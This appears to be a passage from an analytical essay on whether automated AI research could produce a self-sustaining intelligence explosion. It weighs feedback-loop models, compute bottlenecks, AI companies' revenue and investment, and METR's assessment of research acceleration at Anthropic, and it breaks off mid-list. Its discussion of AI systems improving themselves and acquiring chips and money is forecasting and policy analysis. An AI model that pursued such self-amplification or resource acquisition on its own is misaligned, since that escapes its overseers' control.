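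The ratio looks well above 1, but the estimate of how much work lies in long tasks comes from only 15 tasks of more than four hours. Including tasks as short as one hour would lower the ratio to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead would have almost the same effect, and doing both would lower it to about 0.5. The method also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while choosing a research problem has neither, so the share of research that AI can do may be growing more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

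To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of the sets, the capability condition in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He considers the data too noisy for a precise probability even if the model is right. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the sets, which is a more robust result because it depends only on comparing the two ratios. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than any other input. Both conditions held in none of the sets with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

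### A case of joint self-amplification

Efficiency and capability are a good example of joint self-amplification. Each can contribute to research that improves both, but neither can sustain acceleration if the other stops improving. They depend on each other more strictly than programming and experimental skill did in the earlier example, where strength in one could partly make up for weakness in the other. In Tadepalli's model, whichever of efficiency and capability is weaker eventually determines the outcome.

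Combining them also makes the candidate more clearly cognitive, because the share of research tasks that AI researchers can perform measures what they can do, while their number does not. As with accuracy and tasks per failure, whether this share can amplify itself for long depends on the scale. On a percentage scale it can't, because it can't rise above 100 per cent. But there is a good reason to count halvings of the human share instead, since each one raises the ceiling on research output by the same factor, whether the human share falls from 50 to 25 per cent or from 2 to 1.

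The model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task. If an AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count it as more efficient at that task, not more capable. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. The Radford problem remains, though it is less serious within a narrow task than for research as a whole.

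### Experiments as a bottleneck

A laboratory needs compute to run AI researchers, to carry out their experiments and to train new models. Cunningham and colleagues treat each of these as a possible bottleneck. Tadepalli's model includes only the first, so we can't use it to test whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the loop. With a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers could leave less compute for experiments.

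In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how easily research labour can replace compute. They show that an explosion requires the two to be good substitutes and self-improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli reports their two very different estimates of the elasticity of substitution. The estimate is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the input is all research compute, but −0.10 (standard error 0.18), effectively zero, when the input is experiments at the scale of the leading models.

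Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. Research output rises about 330-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and 32-fold if it is 1. If it is zero, output doesn't rise at all, because the extra researchers have no compute to run experiments.

Ho and Whitfill assume an intermediate elasticity of 1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, growth in labour alone has only a third of the effect, so they divide every estimate of r by three. The figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their central estimates end up below 1. For progress to accelerate on this assumption, the unadjusted r would have to be above 3, which is near the top of Eth and Davidson's range.

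Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so a fixed stock of chips could support more of them over time. But as Chan and colleagues warned, experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs. If so, the near-zero elasticity is the relevant one.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the matter. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers, or it could check how often methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. They admit that the second study may need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which very few organisations can afford.

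### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving a gain of only about 2.6-fold that was the same at every scale. That is 0.09 logarithmic points a year, about a tenth of most other estimates. If past efficiency gains depended on ever larger training runs, they may overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

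Tadepalli gives this low figure a weight of one-sixth in his estimate of efficiency growth. Half the weight goes to a study that found the compute needed to run models at a fixed score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. Two estimates of training efficiency, for language models and computer vision, make up the rest. Leaving out the low figure and splitting its weight between the two training estimates would raise the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to about 1.24. Using the low figure alone would reduce the ratio to 0.10, and no plausible rate of capability progress could then sustain the loop.

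The low figure is probably too pessimistic for a leading laboratory, because one that already has an enormous stock of chips would get most of the benefit of a new scale-dependent method straight away, without buying more. But the figure is a reason for caution, because researchers made those discoveries while training runs were growing, and some of the discoveries might have looked unpromising if the runs had stayed small. We don't know how many methods of this kind remain to be found at today's scale.

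## Testing resource acquisition

Estimates of the workforce loop usually hold the stock of chips fixed, but AI companies keep adding to theirs. They spend much of the money they get from customers and investors on hardware. Good similarly suggested that a machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The candidate for G is then the ability to obtain money, chips, energy and data. This ability is easier to measure than intelligence, because dollars, chips and megawatts all have a true zero, but it is less clearly a cognitive capacity.

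### Skill and possessions

Resource acquisition is partly cognitive. Persuading investors, selling a service and finding cheap electricity all take thought, and we can compare how well two systems do them. But building a successor requires chips, and a system can have chips without any skill at acquiring them.

Possessions can also grow without any thinking. At 5 per cent interest, a savings account turns $100 into $105 in a year and $200 into $210. If G is the balance and G′ is the balance a year later, the improvement factor is always 1.05, so takeoff and strict tracking both hold. A capacity can therefore meet the formal condition without being cognitive, so we have to settle whether it is cognitive when we choose G.

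Chalmers assumes that anyone with a capacity will use it if they are motivated enough and in reasonably favourable circumstances. He doesn't say whether those circumstances include enough resources, and whether design skill counts as self-amplifying can depend on this. Suppose an AI system owns 10,000 chips. With only those chips, it can design a successor 5 per cent better than itself, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. With as many chips as it needs, it can design a successor twice as good as itself, and so can each system that follows.

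The same design skill in the same system can count as self-amplifying or not, depending on how many chips favourable circumstances include. If they include enough chips, the improvement factor is 2 in every generation, so design skill is self-amplifying and the chip shortage is only a defeater. If they include only the chips the system owns, the factor starts at 1.05 and falls, so design skill is not self-amplifying.

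Chalmers leans towards treating shortages as circumstances, since he lists resource limits among the defeaters. He grants that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of resources such as energy, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI and thinks something similar applies to money. He gives no figures for either. Counting resource limits as defeaters makes his argument less useful as a forecast, because the condition "absent defeaters" then sets aside what may be the largest practical obstacle.

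The alternative is to count getting the chips as part of what a system has to do. Two identical copies of a model would then differ in creation capacity if one were at a rich company and the other at a poor one. The capacity would therefore belong to the company, including its staff, money and data centres, rather than to the model alone.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen would widen the boundary further. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, he argues that intelligence depends on rich and constant interaction with the outside world, so it can't grow in a closed system. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain. On that view, chips, customers and data sources are part of the system that becomes more intelligent, so an AI without them doesn't have the full capacity.

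Chalmers has some reason to agree, since he and the philosopher Andy Clark had argued that a mind can extend into its surroundings. His paper also lists a more sophisticated environment as one way to make a brain more intelligent. AI development partly supports Heylighen's claim too, because models learn from data that people produced and run on hardware that people supply. But some AI systems have beaten the best human work on code optimisation just by running programs and checking the results. They needed chips but very little contact with the world outside the computer, so Heylighen's claim looks too strong for skills whose results a computer can check.

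### From better AI to more compute

In this loop, a better model brings in more money, the money buys compute and data, and a developer uses these to train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can describe either a whole economy, where the money is national output, or a single company, where it is revenue. They consider it self-evident that the company version is already operating. Growth can also produce more data for training.

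There is some direct evidence for the first step. According to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent as demand picked up for its newer models and business products. Better marketing could also have raised demand, but the growth is what we would expect if capability brings in money.

The third step depends on design skill. A company with a million chips and no working training method could not build a successor. Even with a good method, adding hardware alone may improve capability much less than adding hardware and improving algorithms together. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Doubling compute alone raises it to 200, doubling efficiency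 alone leaves it at 100, and doubling both raises it to 400.

So resource acquisition does not amplify itself unaided. It might amplify itself while an existing training method keeps working at larger scales. If the method also has to improve, resource acquisition and design skill might be self-amplifying together.

### When the economic loop sustains itself

Davidson and colleagues combine the technological loop, in which research in one sector helps research in others, with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition for AI development:

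core loop + training loop + research loop > 1

In the core loop, better algorithms produce better AI, which finds better algorithms. In the training loop, better AI brings in money that buys training compute and data. In the research loop, the money buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. The strengths of the loops add up, so three loops that would each die out alone can be self-amplifying together. For example, strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 total 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

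The training loop needs no new algorithms, which makes it the purest test of resource acquisition. Its strength is

(effect of capability on the budget) × (effect of training compute and data on capability)

Both effects are elasticities. On a capability scale based on Epoch AI's index, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of training compute at about 6.5. If we ignore data, the loop sustains itself when the effect of capability on the budget is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. So each additional index point must raise the budget by about 15 per cent, or closer to 17 per cent with exact compounding.

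On this estimate, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 index points. The loop accelerates if those 4.5 points more than double the budget, because the company can then buy its next doubling of compute in less time than the last. The table applies the growth equation with compute as the growing quantity.

| Budget gain from one index point | Budget after compute doubles | Exponent m | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
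|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| 17% | 2.0 times | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 1.45 | 0.73 |

The calculation generously assumes that the rate at which the company adds compute rises in proportion to its budget, that chips never wear out, and that their price stays the same however many the company buys. If doubling the budget bought only 1.5 times as many chips, because the extra demand pushed up prices, the threshold would rise from 17 to 30 per cent. But the calculation also leaves out data, the core loop and the research loop, all of which would lower the threshold.

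Even a modest economic contribution can matter when the other loops are strong. In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth then reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but that is a substantial assumption.

### Money earned and money advanced

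Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic growing much faster. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The number of business customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A 14-fold rise in revenue over those 16 points is growth of about 18 per cent per point, just above the 17 per cent threshold. A threefold rise would be growth of only about 7 per cent per point.

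These figures are rough, partly because the dates for revenue and capability don't match exactly. The 18 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of capability, because the calculation attributes the whole increase to better models, when some customers would have arrived anyway as AI became more familiar. Revenue also differs from the budget, because AI companies spend a great deal of outside funding.

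In 2026, investors are funding more of OpenAI's spending than customers are. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80 per cent more than it had earlier projected, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI also expects revenue to rise from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). If revenue arrives as cash, customers are covering about 44 per cent of OpenAI's spending in 2026 and would cover about 72 per cent in 2027.

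That forecast may be too optimistic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had not changed in two months and that quarterly results were running nearly 20 per cent below internal projections.

Anthropic comes closer to covering its own costs. According to Tully, its operations left it with $3.45 billion in cash in the first half of 2026 after paying for equipment. It earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. But it raised $65 billion from investors in May, and Dina reports that its stock market listing in November raised more than $100 billion. Together, these sums are nearly 50 times the half-year cash surplus.

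Revenue from customers is evidence that capability brings in resources, because customers pay for what a model can do now. Investment speeds up the loop by letting a company buy compute years before it could afford to from sales, but the loop's speed then depends on investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

Beliefs about profit seem to matter as much as beliefs about capability. While Anthropic was raising its $100 billion, OpenAI was trying to close a scaled-back round of $20 billion. Dina cites *Financial Times* figures that put OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

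A company that commits to buying hardware on the basis of expected revenue still has to pay if sales disappoint, and investors may then be less willing to help. Anthropic's prospectus lists about $630 billion of computing contracts, and the company cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value. The part it cannot cancel equals more than nine years of revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026.

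All these figures describe companies, whose managers sign the contracts and seek investment. AI contributes mainly by being worth paying for. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that better AI attracts resources to its developers, but little evidence of how well an AI system would acquire resources for itself.

### Factories, power stations and neighbours

Buying existing chips can be quick, but increasing the world's supply is slower because a large chip factory or power station usually takes several years to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If each expansion had to wait for revenue from the last one and took three years to build, it would have to multiply the stock about 36-fold to sustain that rate.

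Builders avoid this problem by starting before the revenue arrives, which is one reason investors matter. Several rounds of construction can then overlap. But advance funding can't shorten the construction itself, and the minimum time needed to build a factory sets a minimum generation time for any loop that depends on new factories. Ord's theorem implies that such a loop could grow very fast but would never reach a vertical asymptote.

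In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours similarly expects that loops outside algorithmic progress may take five to 20 years rather than a few months. That is fast enough for an explosion by Chalmers's standard, which requires each step to take decades at most, but too slow for the looser definition of Chan and colleagues, which requires years of progress within months.

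Local opposition can also block data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a seventh of the value of Anthropic's contracts, so opposition has not yet come close to stopping the expansion. Restrictions on releasing models could slow the loop at an earlier point by reducing the revenue that pays for the next round of hardware.

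In Chalmers's terms, local opposition is a motivational defeater, because people are choosing to prevent something that developers could otherwise do, while an electricity shortage is a situational defeater. The distinction has some practical value because AI might help design better power stations, but better designs won't necessarily persuade local opponents.

### Rivals for the same chips

A chip in one company's data centre is unavailable to anyone else, whereas one laboratory's model can become a better programmer without making its rivals' models worse. A company with 10 per cent of the world's AI chips can double its share only three times, to 80 per cent, and after that it can grow only slightly faster than the total supply. Resource acquisition by a single actor could therefore look self-amplifying for several rounds and then stop, even if the actor kept getting better at acquiring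 resources.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the supply of chips is growing now. Suppose a developer uses 5 per cent of the world's AI chips for its largest training run. If the compute for that run grew 4.5-fold a year, the world's stock of those chips grew 3.3-fold and runs stayed the same length, the developer would need every chip in the world within ten years.

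Competition also weakens the link between capability and revenue. A company whose model becomes better than its competitors' can take their customers, but if every model improves by one index point, no company gains an advantage, and total revenue rises only if customers want to spend more on AI. If it does, AI companies may bid against each other for the same chips, and part of the extra money will go to higher prices. Measurements from one successful company, such as the 18 per cent for Anthropic, therefore tend to overstate the strength of the loop for the whole industry.

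Total spending has a limit too. If OpenAI's revenue of $35 billion tripled every year, it would reach about $230 trillion after eight years, roughly twice the output of the world economy. Long before then, AI revenue could keep growing at that rate only if AI made the economy grow much faster. There is little sign of this so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 per cent over the next three.

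Those expectations are for AI that helps people with part of their work, and they could be far too low if AI did nearly all of it. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research. The supply of chips and power could then multiply with less need for human labour, although land and raw materials might still be scarce. But making more machines from existing designs doesn't make them more intelligent. Whether target capacities such as scientific ability also rose would depend on how much the extra compute improved training, and on whether anyone was improving the designs.

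## Measuring the feedback loop inside an AI laboratory

In an AI laboratory, programming skill, research taste, the number of AI researchers and the supply of chips all rise together, and nobody can hold three of them constant to measure the effect of the fourth. An alternative is to treat the laboratory as one system and ask how much a slightly better model speeds up work on the next one. Cunningham and colleagues do this by tracing a single improvement through the feedback loop.

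### Three factors to multiply

Suppose a laboratory makes its algorithms more efficient. Its models become more capable, the better models add to its research effort, and the extra effort makes the algorithms more efficient again. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The returns ratio, r, measures the returns to research. The other two factors are elasticities. One is the percentage rise in research effort when models become 1 per cent more capable, and the other is the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

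We can call the product the strength of the loop. If it is 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency eventually leads to another gain of 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. If it is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

Research effort here includes staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues combine these inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. A laboratory that spends well shifts money between inputs until an extra dollar is equally useful in each, so an input's share of the budget indicates how much 1 per cent more of it is worth. If staff made up a third of the budget and tripled in a year, while compute made up the rest and grew 3.3-fold, research effort would grow about 3.2-fold.

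Researchers can use this method without knowing whether a better model helps through better code, better ideas or the number of copies running. But the result applies to the whole laboratory, including its people and chips, and not to any one capacity of the model.

### Calibrating the loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates the index using a method from Ho and colleagues, which fits one score to each model's results on many benchmarks. The zero of the index is arbitrary, but this does not affect the calculation here, which uses only differences between scores.

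They estimate the returns to research, r, from a study in which algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. They estimate that research effort also roughly tripled, which makes r equal to 1. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use the trend across models, in which one more index point goes with about 17 per cent more training compute. They assume that 17 per cent more efficiency has the same effect as 17 per cent more compute.

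Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on how much a model that scores one point higher raises research effort, so they work out how large the increase would have to be. When r is 1, a 17 per cent gain in efficiency means the laboratory needs 17 per cent more research effort just to maintain its pace. For progress to speed up, the higher-scoring model must therefore raise research effort by more than 17 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15 per cent because they leave out compounding.

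They then compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff reported. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, staff reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. The strength of the loop is about 0.56, so on these figures acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

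The staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it isn't quite right to combine the two figures. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very likely too high. They cite an early 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold speed-up over 16 points would be only 4.4 per cent per point. But 9 per cent is an average over a period that began when AI gave little help, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

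### How the verdict depends on r

The estimates of r for language models vary about threefold. If we keep the 9 per cent and change only r, we get:

| Basis for r | r | Threshold per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, counting papers | 1.89 | 8% | 1.06 |
| Tadepalli's efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 14% | 0.60 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's spending and staff | 0.96 | 16% | 0.54 |
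| Ho and Whitfill, papers, with compute fixed | 0.63 | 24% | 0.35 |

If r is 1.89, the threshold falls just below 9 per cent and the conclusion reverses. The same happens for any value of r above about 1.8.

But it may be wrong to combine the 1.89 with the 9 per cent. Ho and Whitfill divided the growth of efficiency by the growth in the number of papers, which reflects researchers' work. In the three-factor condition, research effort also includes compute. If extra compute contributed to past progress, their method attributes some of its effect to researchers, and the estimate of r is too high.

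The fourfold figure has a similar problem because it describes staff output rather than total research effort. If staff account for a third of research input, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 2.9 per cent per index point. Even with r at 1.89, the strength of the loop would then be 0.35, as in the last row of the table. I therefore do not take the flip as evidence that the loop already sustains itself, but it does show that the original verdict is not robust.

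The figures also cover different periods. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study, and a more recent estimate for the whole of AI development is tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent. But research effort has probably been growing faster too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent.

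Researchers could also estimate the missing factor from this spending, without asking staff how productive they feel. Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labour as K × C^γ, where K is the compute for running AI researchers, C is their capability, and γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. The response of research effort to capability is γ multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Estimates from 2023 put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would reach the 15 per cent threshold only if running AI took about half of the research budget. At 0.15, it would fall slightly short even if running AI took the whole budget. However, those estimates predate coding agents, and no laboratory publishes the share it spends on running AI.

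### Code counts and self-reports

Most public evidence on how much AI helps researchers comes from counts of code and from surveys. AI's share of the code is the easiest figure to misread. If coding takes 30 per cent of a project's time and AI does it all instantly, AI's share of the code is 100 per cent, but the project goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much finished code into their shared code base per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. AI may write longer programs for the same job, and researchers may write tools they would once have done without.

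Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what the eightfold figure implies if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is the hardest to accept, because it assumes away Anthropic's own reason for distrusting the figure.

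Laboratories can ask staff directly how much AI increases their output. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier staff survey as evidence. METR (2026) reviewed that report and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

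The best-known example of miscalibration is a randomised trial that METR (2025) ran with experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but they believed that AI had made them faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason to distrust surveys.

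When METR tried to repeat the experiment with later tools, developers had become reluctant to work without AI, so they held back the tasks where it would help most. One developer told METR (2026) that they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and another that takes five hours either way. AI cuts the total from 25 hours to seven, a speed-up of 3.6 times, but if the developer submits only the second task, the trial will find no speed-up. A randomised trial can therefore underestimate the benefit of AI, even when a survey overestimates it.

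### METR's assessment of Anthropic

We can measure how quickly a laboratory's models improve instead of asking about productivity. METR did this at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

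METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

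Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos brought a single jump without changing the underlying rate.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most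 important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

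The redactions make it harder to check why progress sped up than whether it did, because the benchmark trend is public but METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are not. The 80 per cent figure is therefore an informed opinion, which deserves some weight because the people who gave it saw much more than we can.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly put AI's effect on its research at less than a factor of two. Its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The difference matters because a doubling due to AI is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks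 from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why, if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

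If better algorithms and more training compute each normally account for half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress and the number of experiments doesn't rise, research labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required increase in labour keeps growing. Cotra roughly estimates that it will be tenfold in late 2026.

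She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models. The agreement between this figure and the calculation is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation allows a wide range and staff have been unreliable judges of their own speed.

Taking both self-reports at face value gives a rough estimate of how much the latest models add. The reported speed-up tripled, from four in March to twelve in the autumn. If Anthropic's best model gained fewer than about seven index points in between, the speed-up rose by more than 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold when r is 1. This estimate again treats staff output as the whole of research effort, but it shows that the response could be much stronger in the most recent models than the average of 9 per cent.

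### Other explanations for the faster pace

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with this method to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

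METR found that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. That fits this explanation fairly well, since an industry-wide trend would already contain OpenAI's earlier speed-up. METR suggests two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. METR also thinks that other factors mattered in late 2025 but that AI sustains the pace now. This is a possible reply to nostalgebraist, but the evidence for it is redacted.

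More data should help to separate the explanations, because a new training method would raise the slope once, while a strengthening feedback loop would keep raising it. To test for acceleration, Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models, and also fits curves that bend steadily upwards. Anthropic's new trend covers about a year, which is too short to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

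Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but disputes how much. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but if AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic also has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so if both inputs double, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent would leave AI with about 44 per cent, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

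Whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on what happens when outside inputs stay fixed, which rules out gains from buying extra compute. For past progress, it is fair to credit AI with the extra compute too, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy it without AI.

### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

Even if AI caused the whole doubling at Anthropic, the loop might still be too weak to sustain acceleration. Laboratories have kept hiring people and adding chips, and even a weak loop multiplies the progress these inputs produce, much as the 1 per cent gain in efficiency grew to 2 per cent when the loop's strength was 0.5.

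In the three-factor model, if the strength of the loop is a constant S below 1 and outside inputs keep growing at their old rates, the pace of progress eventually rises by a factor of 1/(1 − S):

| Strength of the loop | Pace with staff and compute growing as before | Pace with staff and compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times the old pace | slows down |
| 0.5 | 2 times | slows down |
| 0.67 | 3 times | slows down |
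| 0.9 | 10 times | slows down |
| above 1 | keeps rising | keeps rising |

METR's speed-up range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond to feedback strengths from about 0.25 to 0.67 if AI caused all of the acceleration and the pace had settled. The strength of 0.56 in the original calibration implies a speed-up of 2.3 times. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

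The pace of progress has probably not settled, however, so measuring it now could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the feedback loop. Suppose that efficiency has been tripling every year, that λ and β are both 1, and that a new tool doubles research effort overnight but brings no further improvement. The pace doubles at once, then slows as the easier ideas run out. A year later it is only 20 per cent faster than before the tool arrived, so a measurement taken soon after the change would greatly exaggerate the lasting effect. Conversely, if each new model helps research more than the last, the loop could already be stronger than the current pace suggests.

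In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. He takes it as only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. A recent rise in capability greatly increased research labour, so the link from capability to labour is stronger than he had thought. But the link from labour to total research effort could still weaken as compute for experiments becomes scarce.

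Davidson argues that the doubling rules out the most severe version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. This holds only to the extent that compute for experiments did not grow along with the labour, an assumption Tadepalli disputes. Davidson also warns that some algorithmic gains may depend on ever larger training runs, as many past gains seem to have done.

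### What laboratories would have to publish

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence can't tell us where automated AI research is heading. It adds that access to better evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most:

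- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories, which requires the training compute of models released since 2024
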